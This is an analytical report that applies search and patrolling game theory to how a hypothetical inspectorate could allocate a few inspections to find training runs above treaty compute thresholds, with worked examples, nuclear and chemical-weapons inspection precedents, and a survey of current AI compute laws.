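# Search games and patrolling games for detecting unauthorised AI training runs with few inspections

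## The detection problem and the games that model it

Search games and patrolling games are mathematical models of a contest in which one side hides something, or acts in secret for a while, and the other has only a few chances to find it. Mathematicians have studied such contests since the 1960s, often with military search or the guarding of buildings in mind. The same structure arises when a rule forbids AI training runs above some size and inspectors can visit only a few of the places where such a run could be under way. The inspectors have to decide where to go, when, and how often.

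In this report, the inspector is the side that looks for forbidden training, and the evader is the side that runs it. A site is a place where training hardware could be located. A look is one inspection of one site, and the inspection budget is the number of looks available in a given period. No published paper appears to solve a search or patrolling game specifically for AI training. The theorems here come from operations research, and the facts about chips and treaties come from work on AI verification. Figures that combine the two are new calculations and are only as reliable as their stated assumptions.

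### What a large training run needs

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computers adjust these numbers repeatedly in small steps, using large amounts of data. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method, including later fine-tuning of a finished model.

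The size of a run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one a single piece of arithmetic. Hardware has a speed in FLOP per second. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion per second in the usual 16-bit format, and any hardware with that speed counts as one H100-equivalent. The length of a run then follows from a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

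Scher and colleagues put a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s at around one week. The division gives 7.3 days if the chips work at full speed throughout. Real runs fall short of that. At half of peak speed, which is an assumption, one H100-equivalent gets through about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and larger runs take this long:

| Size of run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
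|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 234 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 years | 234 days | 23 days |

This is why the largest runs have needed thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer with too few chips would wait years for a result. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 10,000 at the same price would cost more than $300 million. The chips must also exchange data at high speed during training, which is one reason they are usually housed together in large data centres. However, *Summary*, a digest of verification research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that monitoring only the large centres would push cheats towards many small ones.

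Most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so finding them in a data centre does not by itself prove that an unauthorised run is under way. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that data-centre inspections will probably need chips with activity logs before they can expose such a run. An inspector can therefore look at the right site and still miss the run. The probability that a look at the right site finds it is called the detection probability, written α.

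The other complication is that the hardware requirement keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years, and a tenth of the chips could produce it in the same training time.

### Compute thresholds and their legal status

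Nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so rules use the amount of computation as a stand-in. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a duty or a ban applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of laws and treaty proposals, reports thresholds that differ by a factor of up to 100,000. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 both used 10^26. Treaty proposals tend to go lower. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21, Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The hardware needed to reach the threshold in a given time varies by the same factor, so an inspectorate enforcing 10^21 would have to look for roomfuls of equipment too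 small to matter under a threshold of 10^26.

The European threshold and a Californian one are both law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Both laws impose duties, mainly of disclosure, on developers who cross the threshold, but neither forbids a run because of its size. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Illinois also requires third-party evaluation. All this assumes that the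 authorities already know about the developer.

The US federal government relies on promises from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan resting on independent audits and internal controls. The government's AI task force and the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, though the accord remains nonbinding, according to a report carried by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors will work for the companies that signed, and their job does not include looking for training runs elsewhere.

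As of early December 2026, Congress is considering stronger measures, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. But evaluators inside a company would see only what it does on its premises, and a dishonest developer might not apply for approval.

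The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to the problem of hidden training runs. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body, and states would update their registers of such clusters at least every 90 days. For sites outside the register, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers, power data and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections. Because the council would decide by consensus, either country could presumably block one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

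No law or agreement in force appears to provide for inspections to find undeclared training runs, so an inspectorate that could use these games is still hypothetical.

### A game with two sites and one look

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Detection is such a game if the inspector tries to maximise the probability of detection and the evader tries to minimise it.

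The smallest useful case has two sites, A and B. The evader must run the training at one of them. The inspector can inspect one site, once, and we assume for now that inspecting the right site always reveals the run. Each entry in the table is the probability of detection.

| | Evader uses A | Evader uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks at A | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector looks at B | 0 | 1 |

If the inspector settles on A, an evader who guesses or learns this can go to B without risk. Settling on B fails in the same way, so neither fixed choice guarantees the inspector any chance of detection.

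The inspector does better by choosing at random, inspecting A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. This is called a mixed strategy. An evader is then detected with probability p at A and 1 − p at B. An evader who knows p will choose the site where detection is less likely, so the inspector can guarantee a detection probability of only min(p, 1 − p). This guarantee is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. At p = 0.7, for example, the evader chooses B and the probability of detection falls to 0.3.

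The evader can do a similar calculation. If the evader uses A with probability q, a look at A succeeds with probability q and a look at B with probability 1 − q. An inspector who knows q chooses the look with the higher probability of success. The evader minimises that probability by setting q = 1/2, which again gives 1/2.

The inspector can thus secure at least 1/2 whatever the evader does, and the evader can hold the inspector to at most 1/2. This shared limit is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value. Patrolling games in continuous time have infinitely many choices, but *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* (2016) proves nearly the same result for them. The patroller has a plan that secures the value, and the attacker can keep the patroller from exceeding it by more than an arbitrarily small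 margin.

The inspector in this example could publish the 50–50 plan in advance without reducing the chance of detection, as long as the result of the coin toss stays secret until the inspectors arrive. If a look at the right site succeeds only with probability α, each 1 in the table becomes α and the value of the game becomes α/2, so α = 0.8 gives a 40% chance of detection. Whether 40% or 50% would deter an evader depends on what the evader stands to gain and lose, which this game leaves out.

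### Three families of model

Larger games differ in what they leave open to each side.

| Family | The evader chooses | The inspector chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Search games | where to hide | which sites to look at, and in what order |
| Patrolling games | where to act, and when to start | which site to visit in each period |
| Inspection games | whether to violate, and when | when to spend a limited number of looks |

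Inspection games came first, and grew out of arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are occasions to cheat, and must decide on each occasion whether to use one. Rufus Isaacs's book *Differential Games* (1965) treated the search for a hidden opponent in a bounded region. Shmuel Gal's *Search Games* (1980) dealt with networks, where the hider can be anywhere along any connection, and Steve Alpern and Gal wrote a standard overview of the field in 2003. Much of this work measures success by the time until detection, whereas a treaty inspector would usually care more about the chance of detection before the run ends. In *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, Clarkson and Lin (2023) study a time-based game played over a list of boxes, each with a known detection probability.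 They remark that solved cases are rare even after some sixty years, and give an algorithm that computes the best strategies numerically.

Patrolling games are much more recent than search games. *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) models a facility such as an airport or an art gallery as a network of rooms. The attacker picks a room and needs m uninterrupted periods there, all within a time limit T. The patroller walks from room to room and wins by visiting the attacked room during those periods. Most earlier models were Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker responds to it. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) identifies the zero-sum treatment as what distinguished the 2011 paper. *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (2017) illustrates the version in which the patrol repeats. With a 24-hour cycle and a five-hour attack,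 an overnight attack might fill hours 22, 23, 24, 1 and 2, and a patrol that visits the room in any of those hours stops it.

In the AI case, m corresponds to the detection window, the time during which inspecting the right site can reveal the run, including any time that evidence remains afterwards. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents lasts 23 days by the earlier calculation. If inspectors plan week by week and the run leaves no evidence, m is a little over three. One difference from the patrolling game is that a patroller in a gallery has to pass through the rooms in between, while an inspector can fly from any site to almost any other.

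### How many looks an inspectorate gets

Nuclear inspections give a sense of scale. In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. In 2023, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the two years were similar, each activity took four or five inspector-days on average.

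The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is smaller, with about 100 inspectors according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. A 2015 OPCW statement in Diplomat Magazine gave the number of industry inspections as 241 a year, or about three for each of the more than 80 states that had chemical plants open to inspection.

Neither figure translates directly into a number of searches for hidden training runs. Most of these visits check what a state has already declared, and the IAEA uses cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. An AI inspectorate would also have to hire from an expensive labour market. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. They recommend continuous monitoring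 as the main layer of an AI treaty, with site visits as a backstop. Precedent seems to support at most a few hundred searches a year, or perhaps a few thousand once the institution is mature. For a new inspectorate, a few dozen would be a safer guess.

### What the models assume

The basic games share several assumptions. Both sides know the inspection budget, the detection probability at each site and the length of the detection window. The evader reasons without error, so the game's value is a worst case for the inspector, and a careless evader is more likely to be caught. The run stays at the site the evader picks, although Clarkson and Lin mention variants in which the hider moves between looks. A look never produces a false alarm. Payoffs depend only on detection, an assumption often dropped in later inspection games because a false accusation can hurt both sides.

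In these models, the hiding space (the set of all sites the evader could use) is also fixed and known to both players. In the two-site game, the inspector is certain that there is no third site. A real inspector works from a site list of the sites it knows of and may visit, but the run may be at a site that is not on the list.

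## Where to look: search games over a known list of sites

This section assumes that the site list is complete, so the forbidden run must be at one of the listed sites. A later section drops this assumption. Game theory is useful here because inspectors are unlikely to be able to visit every site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as usable today but too labour-intensive to scale well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspections for undeclared AI clusters, with satellite images and public reports helping to identify suspect sites. An inspectorate using this approach would have n suspect sites but only k inspections, with k well below n. The theorems below come from search theory, and the AI examples use invented numbers to illustrate them.

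### Identical sites

Suppose a run is at one of n identical sites, and inspecting that site always reveals it. The inspector chooses k of the n sites at random, with every set of k equally likely. Each site is then inspected with probability k/n, which is called its coverage. The inspector therefore finds the run with probability k/n, wherever it is.

The evader can limit the chance of detection to k/n by picking a site uniformly at random. Whichever k sites the inspector visits, they then contain the run with probability k/n. Since the inspector can also guarantee k/n, that is the value of the game. Inspecting 10 of 200 sites gives a 5% chance of detection. If inspecting the right site reveals the run only with probability α, the value falls to αk/n.

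Real inspectorates work at about this scale. The OPCW's largest category of plants had 4,278 inspectable sites and a budget of 169 inspections for 2015, according to the OPCW slides *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). Spread evenly, those inspections would cover about 4% of the sites in a year.

The relevant figure could be even lower for a government that cheats, because it would presumably hide a run on its own territory. In that case, n and k should count only the sites and looks in that country. Treaties often limit the looks. According to the OPCW's *Methodology for the Selection of Other Chemical Production Facilities for Inspection* (2011), the number of inspections a state can receive at these facilities each year is at most three plus 5% of its number of declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 1,000 plants therefore has an average coverage of at most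 2%, however large the worldwide budget is.

The random draw is easy to organise. Five looks at 25 sites allow 53,130 different sets, but the inspector does not need all of them. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, arranges the sites in a circle, starts at a random one and proceeds clockwise. If the inspector stops after five, there are only 25 possible plans, and each site appears in five of them, so each has the required 20% chance of being inspected. However, anyone who knows the method and learns which site was inspected first can work out the other four. This is harmless if the run cannot move or stop, but the timing of visits (the subject of the next section) may give the evader a chance to react.

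### When some sites are harder to check

Detection probabilities will probably differ between sites. One data centre may keep good activity logs and another none. Let α_i be the probability that a look at site i reveals a run there, and c_i the coverage of site i. An evader at site i is caught with probability c_i × α_i. An evader who knows the coverage goes wherever this product is smallest, so the inspector should make it the same everywhere. Call the common figure V. Then

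c_i = V ÷ α_i

and since the coverages must add up to the k looks available,

V = k ÷ (1/α_1 + 1/α_2 + … + 1/α_n)

No other plan can guarantee a higher chance of detection, because that would require higher coverage at every site, and total coverage would then exceed k.

The evader can limit the inspector's chance of success to V by using site i with a probability proportional to 1/α_i. A look at any site then has the same chance of success, namely 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/α_i. Because the run is at only one site, the chances from k looks at different sites can be added, which gives V. Both sides favour the sites that are hard to check, the evader because a look there often fails and the inspector because it must make up for those failures with more visits.

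Consider 25 sites, of which five are easy to check (α = 0.9) and 20 are hard (α = 0.5), and an inspector with five looks. The sum of the 1/α_i is 5/0.9 + 20/0.5 = 45.6, so the value is 5/45.6, or about 11%. Two simpler plans do worse:

| Plan | Coverage of each easy site | Coverage of each hard site | Detection at an easy site | Detection at a hard site | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
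| Coverage proportional to 1/α | 12% | 22% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Equal coverage | 20% | 20% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Only the five easy sites | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Judging an inspectorate on how thorough its visits are could push it towards the five easy sites, where its inspectors would almost never miss a run, and the evader would then use one of the others. Covering all sites equally lowers the value by only one percentage point here, so an inspector with poor estimates of α would not lose much by doing so. Better inspections at the hard sites matter more. Raising their α from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the value to 12.9%, nearly as much as a sixth look would (13.2%), while making inspections of the easy sites perfect lifts it only to 11.1%.

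To carry out the plan, the inspector has to turn the coverages into a choice of five sites. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) prove in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* that this is always possible if no coverage exceeds one and the coverages add up to no more than the number of looks. They designed their model for cases such as police searching warehouses for drugs, and they give a fast method for constructing the random draw. In the 25-site example, the draw can be constructed by hand. The inspector visits one easy site and four hard ones in 61% of rounds, and five hard ones in the other 39%, choosing at random within each type.

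The formula for V fails when it requires a coverage above one. Shmuel Gal and Jérôme Casas solved this case in *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations*, a 2014 paper about predators and prey, in which prey may escape even after being found. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) restates the result as the lower of V and the smallest α_i. In the 25-site example, this would matter only with 23 looks or more. Suppose instead that 24 sites have α = 0.9 and one has α = 0.05. With five looks, the formula would give 10.7%, but this would require a coverage above two at the site with the low α. The evader always goes to that site, the inspector always visits it, and the chance of detection is 5%. Matching that 5% at the other 24 sites takes only 1.3 looks on average, so more than half of the budget adds nothing to the guarantee. The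 inspectorate should spend its money on a better way to check the site with the low α.

### Search times and repeated looks

So far every search has taken the same time, and no site has been searched more than once. Suppose instead that a hard site in the 25-site example takes two days and an easy one takes one day. Alpern and Lee solve a game with two types of site like this, provided that the search times fit the time budget. With four days the value is 4.7%, and with six it is 7.0%. With five days it is only 5.0%, because the inspector can search at most two hard sites, and the fifth day goes to an easy site that the evader was already avoiding. In one of Alpern and Lee's own examples, with five sites that take one to five units of time, raising the budget from five units to six does not change the value. Before paying for an extra day, an inspectorate should therefore check what it would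 let a team finish.

Inspectors may also return to a site. In most of the mathematics of repeated search, the goal is to minimise the expected time until detection, and each search of the right site is assumed to have an independent chance of success. If the inspector has estimates of where the run is and the evader does not react, the best rule is to search whichever site currently has the highest chance of success per unit of time.

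Comparing the two possible orders for a pair of looks shows why. Suppose the next two looks are at A and B. The look at A takes s days and finds the run with probability a, and the look at B takes t days and finds it with probability b. Going to A first delays a success at B by s days, which adds b × s days to the search on average. Going to B first adds a × t days. So A should come first if b × s is less than a × t, or equivalently if a/s is greater than b/t. David Blackwell was the first to solve this problem, and Lidbetter gives a graphical proof for search orders of any length.

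Each failed look changes the chances. Suppose the run is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4. A look at A takes two days with α = 0.5, and a look at B takes three days with α = 0.9. The rates are 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.15 a day at A and 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.12 at B, so the inspector starts with A. If that look fails, the rate at A halves to 0.075 and the inspector goes to B. If the look at B also fails, B's rate falls to 0.012, so the inspector makes the next three looks at A.

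How the inspector breaks ties matters if the evader can anticipate the rule. Suppose there are two identical sites with one-day looks and α = 0.5, and the evader picks between them with equal probability. Both sites are equally good places to start. After a failed look at A, the run is at B with probability 2/3, so the inspector goes to B, and after a second failure the probabilities are equal again. Lidbetter uses this case to show that many search orders can be equally good against a fixed hiding plan. These orders are not equally good against an evader who knows which one the inspector will use. If the inspector always settles ties in favour of A, the order is A, B, A, B and so on. A run at A then takes three looks to find on average and a run at B takes four, so the evader chooses B. Tossing a coin for the starting site makes the average 3.5 looks at both sites.

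If both sides play optimally, searching n identical sites with one-day looks and detection probability α takes an average of n/α − (n − 1)/2 looks. With 25 sites, this is 13 looks if detection is perfect and 38 if α = 0.5, so halving the detection probability almost triples the search. The search takes even longer if the evader can switch sites after every failed look. A 1962 result that Clarkson and Lin cite gives the expected search time in that case as the sum of t_i/α_i over all sites, where t_i is the time a look at site i takes and α_i is the detection probability there. For the 25 sites with α = 0.5, this is 50 looks.

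When sites differ, the evader can choose each with probability proportional to t_i/α_i, which makes every site equally attractive for the inspector's first look. This plan is often optimal, but not always. In an example worked by Lidbetter, each look takes one day and detects the run, if it is there, with probability 1/2 at site 1 and 15/16 at site 2. The proportional plan puts the run at site 1 with probability 65%, but the optimal probability is 79%, because a single failed look at site 2 practically rules it out and so helps the inspector direct the rest of the search. The inspector's best reply is to start at site 1 every time, then go to site 2 on the second look in 84% of searches and on the third look in the rest. The optimal plan raises the expected number of looks only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.49.

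No general formula exists for such games. Clarkson and Lin's algorithm starts with a short list of search orders and works in rounds:

1. Find the hiding plan that makes the search last longest if the inspector may use only the orders on the list. Its expected search time is an upper bound on the true value, because the inspector could have used other orders too.
2. Use the chance-per-day rule to find the best search order against that hiding plan. Its expected search time is a lower bound, because the evader may have a better plan.
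3. Add this order to the list and repeat until the two bounds almost meet.

The output is a hiding plan, a random mixture of search orders, and a value accurate to any chosen margin. For eight sites, the bounds came within 0.1% of each other after an average of 73 rounds. Clarkson and Lin also tested the simple t_i/α_i plan on thousands of random games with detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and in 95% of them it came within 1.8% of the longest search the evader could achieve. They tested no more than eight sites, and the model leaves out travel time between sites.

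There are two problems with applying this to AI inspections. The first is that the inspector has a deadline, and the search plan with the shortest average time may not be the most likely to meet it. This may be less serious than it looks. Clarkson and Lin cite a proof by Lin and Singham that, in a closely related game, the same search plan is best for every deadline, although Alpern and Lee say only that this is sometimes true. I would worry more about the second problem, which is independence.

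If inspectors miss a run because a site keeps no usable logs, a second visit will probably miss it for the same reason, so going back helps much less than the model implies.

### Sites that are worth different amounts

In the games so far, every undetected run is equally bad. A site with more hardware can support a larger run, so both sides should care more about it. Von Neumann's original hide-and-seek game, published in 1953, had hiding places of different value. Bahamondes and Dahan cite a solution by Dziubiński and Roy for several inspectors and several hidden objects.

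Let v_i be the value to the evader of an undetected run at site i, and assume the inspector loses the same amount. A detected run is worth nothing. The evader's expected gain at site i is v_i × (1 − c_i × α_i), and the inspector now equalises this gain, instead of the chance of detection, across the sites worth covering. The inspector never looks at a site where an undetected run would be worth less than the evader can expect elsewhere.

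Suppose that the five easy sites hold 10,000 H100-equivalents each and the 20 hard ones 5,000 each, and that a run is worth as much as the hardware it uses. With five looks, the inspector now covers each large site with a probability of 58% and each small one with a probability of 10%, compared with 12% and 22% when all the sites were worth the same. The chance of detection is 53% at a large site and 5% at a small one, and the evader uses a small site 94% of the time. On average the inspector catches 8% of runs, down from 11%.

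Inspections still reduce the evader's expected gain from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 4,700. Nearly all of this reduction comes from driving the evader to smaller sites, not from catching anyone, so an inspectorate that reported only its detections would understate its effect.

Inspections can also do harm, for example by interrupting honest work or exposing trade secrets. *Alignment Games* (Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter, 2025) studies games in which the searcher is penalised both for what it misses and for searching where there is nothing. ("Alignment" here means matching an action to a hidden state, not AI alignment.) In one of these games, the hider occupies an arc of fixed length on a circle, and the searcher chooses how much of the circle to search. The searcher does best by searching either the whole circle or none of it. If the hider occupies 1/25 of the circle, searching is worthwhile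 only if the penalty for missing a given length is at least 24 times the penalty for searching the same length in vain. By analogy, routine random inspections of 25 suspect sites make sense only if a missed run is much worse than a wasted visit. Supporters of a ban would surely say this is true of very large training runs.

### Publishing the probabilities

States will want to know how an inspectorate picks its targets, if only to check that it isn't singling them out. As in the two-site game, the inspector can tell them the probabilities without helping an evader. The 11% in the 25-site example already assumes that the evader knows every coverage and responds as well as possible, so publishing the coverages cannot lower it. Conitzer (2016) makes the general point in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to announce in advance is the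 same as the best one to keep secret, so announcing it neither helps nor harms the inspector.

The draw itself must stay secret, because an evader who knows which five sites the inspectors will visit can use one of the other 20 with no chance of detection. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) therefore assumes that the attacker may know the defender's probabilities but has to plan the attack before the draw takes place. An AI inspectorate would have to ensure this by drawing each site as late as its travel plans allow.

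The OPCW's use of a published formula shows that one is politically possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to select these plants at random, and the OPCW's 2011 methodology sets out how. Each plant gets a score based on its number of production units, the amount and type of chemicals it makes, and the time since its last inspection. For plants it has never inspected, the OPCW takes 85% of its selections from the top-scoring third in each country, 10% from the middle third and 5% from the bottom. A computer then draws the plants, with extra weight for geographical balance. According to Gulay and Forman, the Director-General runs the program and gives the list to the inspection branch. Because the selection is annual, some of the plants' names presumably have to stay secret for months.

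A plant in the top third is about 17 times as likely to be selected for inspection as one in the bottom third. In the search game, this makes sense only if plants in the bottom third would be little use to a cheater. The OPCW describes the split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. Its score leaves out how likely inspectors are to miss something at a given plant, although in the search game that is one of the main reasons to visit a site more often.

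Publishing the inspector's mixed strategy can affect the outcome when the game is not zero-sum, as when an evader values a site for reasons that do not matter to the inspector, such as cheap electricity. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player who would get 1 by moving at the same time as the opponent can get almost 2.5 by announcing a mixed strategy first. Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have both used schedules based on this kind of announced randomisation. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) prove that in a broad class of these games, including the airport's, the best strategy to announce is also a best reply if the attacker has seen nothing, so a defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has been watching. This can fail if the attacker strikes several targets at once, so it may not hold for training runs spread over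 several sites.

### Evaders who do not optimise

A real evader probably won't solve equations to decide where to hide a training run. The evader may be a company that uses the data centre it already has, or an official who picks a site out of habit. People are also bad at acting randomly. *Being Hunted* (Lidbetter, 2015) describes two fugitives in a British television programme whose pursuers spotted a pattern, predicted their bus route and caught them within days.

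The inspector's guarantee does not depend on the evader being clever. In the 25-site example, the chance of detection is 11% at every site, so it is 11% whether the evader picks a site strategically, out of habit or at random. Only the claim that the inspector cannot do better than 11% assumes a capable evader.

This also means that an inspector who sticks to the plan gains nothing from the evader's mistakes. Visiting the five easy sites instead would succeed 18% of the time against an evader who picks among the 25 sites with equal probability, and 45% of the time against one who uses an easy site half of the time. But if the inspector has misjudged the evader, the chance of success could be zero.

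A compromise is to follow the safe plan in 80% of rounds and visit the five easy sites in the other 20%. The guarantee falls from 11% to 8.8%, and the chance of catching the evader who uses easy sites half of the time rises to 17.8%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the inspector knows about the evader's habits. A new AI inspectorate would know very little because it would have no record of past violations to learn from, so the safe plan seems the better starting point. A computer should make the random draw, because inspectors' own choices can also follow habits.

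The guarantee is more vulnerable to errors about the sites. If α at the hard sites is really 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same plan catches an evader there only 6.6% of the time. The best plan for the true figure would have raised the guarantee only to 6.9%. The larger error is that the inspectorate may already have promised the treaty's members 11%.

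## When to look: patrol schedules and the length of a run

In the last section's search games, the run stayed at its site until an inspector found it, so the inspector only had to decide where to look. Real runs end after days or months, and an inspector who arrives too late may find only idle chips. The evader can also choose when to start. Patrolling games account for both facts. The theorems in this section come from the literature on these games, and the inspection examples apply them with invented numbers.

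### The patrolling game

In the patrolling game of Alpern and colleagues, an attacker needs m uninterrupted periods in one room of a building, and a patroller tries to be there during at least one of them. Formally, the building is a graph, a set of n nodes (the rooms) with links (the doors) between some of them. In each period the patroller either stays put or crosses one link, and neither side sees what the other is doing.

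| Patrolling game | AI inspections | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| n nodes | Sites on the site list | Good, if the list is complete |
| One period | The time between two visits | Good |
| m periods | The detection window | Good, but the evader can change its length |
| Time limit T | How long the inspections continue | Loose |
| Links | Which sites a team can reach in time for its next visit | Poor, since a team can usually fly to any of them |
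| The patroller always notices an attack | A look at the right site always reveals the run | Poor, since α may be well below 1 |
| An attack always takes place | The evader always goes ahead | Poor, since inspections may deter it |

The links make the most difference to the mathematics. Because inspectors can fly, a link joins almost every pair of nodes, which makes the graph close to complete. On the last row, Alpern and colleagues reply that guards have to plan as if an attack will come, and that a wider model of deterrence would need the chance of interception as an input anyway.

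### What the value depends on

For any graph, the value lies between 1/n and m/n. The patroller can pick a node at random and wait there, which stops the attack with probability 1/n. The attacker can fix a time and attack a node picked at random. Since the patroller can reach at most m different nodes in m periods, the probability of stopping this attack is at most m/n.

The patroller can intercept an attack with probability m/n if the graph has a tour that passes through every node once and ends where it began. The patroller starts at a random point on the tour and keeps going round it. During any attack the patroller then visits m different nodes, and each node is equally likely to be among them. If m is at least n, the patroller completes the tour during the attack and always wins.

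A complete graph has many such tours, so the value for inspectors who can fly anywhere is m/n, the same as for a simple ring of n nodes. Extra links never hurt the patroller, but they don't help once there is one tour. Alpern and colleagues suggest that designers of a building should include one circular route and not expect much from further corridors. For an inspectorate, this means that being able to fly from any site to any other helps only once the evader can see where the inspectors have been.

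A row of rooms is harder to guard because it has no tour. The patroller must turn round at each end, so a round trip takes 2(n − 1) periods and includes only one visit to each end room. The attacker can exploit this by picking an end at random. If n is at most m + 1, the value is m/(2(n − 1)). With five rooms and m = 4, the patroller stops 50% of attacks in a row and 80% in a ring.

In longer rows, the attacker may also have to match the time to the place. Alpern and colleagues work out the game for a row of six rooms with m = 3 and five periods. The value is 37.5%, and to keep the patroller to that, the attacker must attack the middle rooms only in the middle of the five periods. An attacker who chose the time without regard to the room would lose at least 43% of the time. Mathematicians solved the game for rows of any length in 2016, but *Continuous Patrolling Games* describes the solution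 as "very complicated". The halls of one huge data centre might form a row like this, but sites in different cities would not.

### Continuous time, repeating schedules and uncertain lengths

In *Continuous Patrolling Games*, the attacker can strike at any moment, not only at the start of a period, and at any point along a network of roads or pipes. If a tour covers the whole network evenly and takes longer than the attack, the value of the game (the chance of interception) is the duration of the attack divided by the time it takes to travel the network once. This is the continuous counterpart of m/n. Patrollers spaced evenly along the tour multiply that chance by their number, so two inspection teams are twice as likely as one to intercept the attack, until detection becomes certain.

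Many of that paper's other solutions hold only for short attacks. A journal editor quoted in the paper thought this restriction realistic because real attackers leave as fast as they can. AI training is unusual because the evader may have to stay at the site for months.

*Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* deals with patrols that must return to their starting point and repeat. It gives a solution for attacks that last two periods, and the value is never more than 2/n. On some graphs, a patrol with an odd number of periods has to waste one of them to get back in time, which lowers the value slightly. This would hardly affect inspectors who can fly anywhere. Repetition is a greater danger for them, because an inspectorate that repeated the same calendar of 24 visits every year would never reach more than 24 sites, and the owner of a site not visited in the first year would know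 that no visit was coming.

The length of a run may also be uncertain, for instance because hardware fails. *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times* covers this kind of case. If an inspector's tour takes longer than any possible run, the chance of detection is proportional to the run's length, m, so only the average length matters. A run that is equally likely to last three or seven months is as likely to be detected as one that lasts five.

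### Forty sites and two visits a month

Suppose the site list has 40 sites and the inspector visits one every half month. A new inspectorate could manage these 24 visits a year. The evader needs five months at one site, which is enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP on about 1,500 H100-equivalents at half of peak speed. Assume for now that a visit to the right site always reveals a run in progress and that a finished run leaves no evidence.

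Ten visits take place during the run, so m = 10. A tour of all 40 sites takes 20 months. If the inspector starts at a random point on the tour, the probability that he or she visits the site during the run is 10/40, or 25%. By the m/n limit, no schedule with this budget can guarantee a higher probability. To be certain of catching a five-month run, the inspector would have to visit all 40 sites every five months, which takes eight visits a month.

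The 25% figure depends on the evader not knowing where the inspectors are on their tour. That is a strong assumption, because anyone who runs a site knows when inspectors were last there.

### Evaders who see the inspectors

When inspectors on a fixed tour leave a site, its owner knows they will be away for 20 months. A five-month run that starts that day will finish before they return, so the guaranteed chance of detection falls from 25% to zero.

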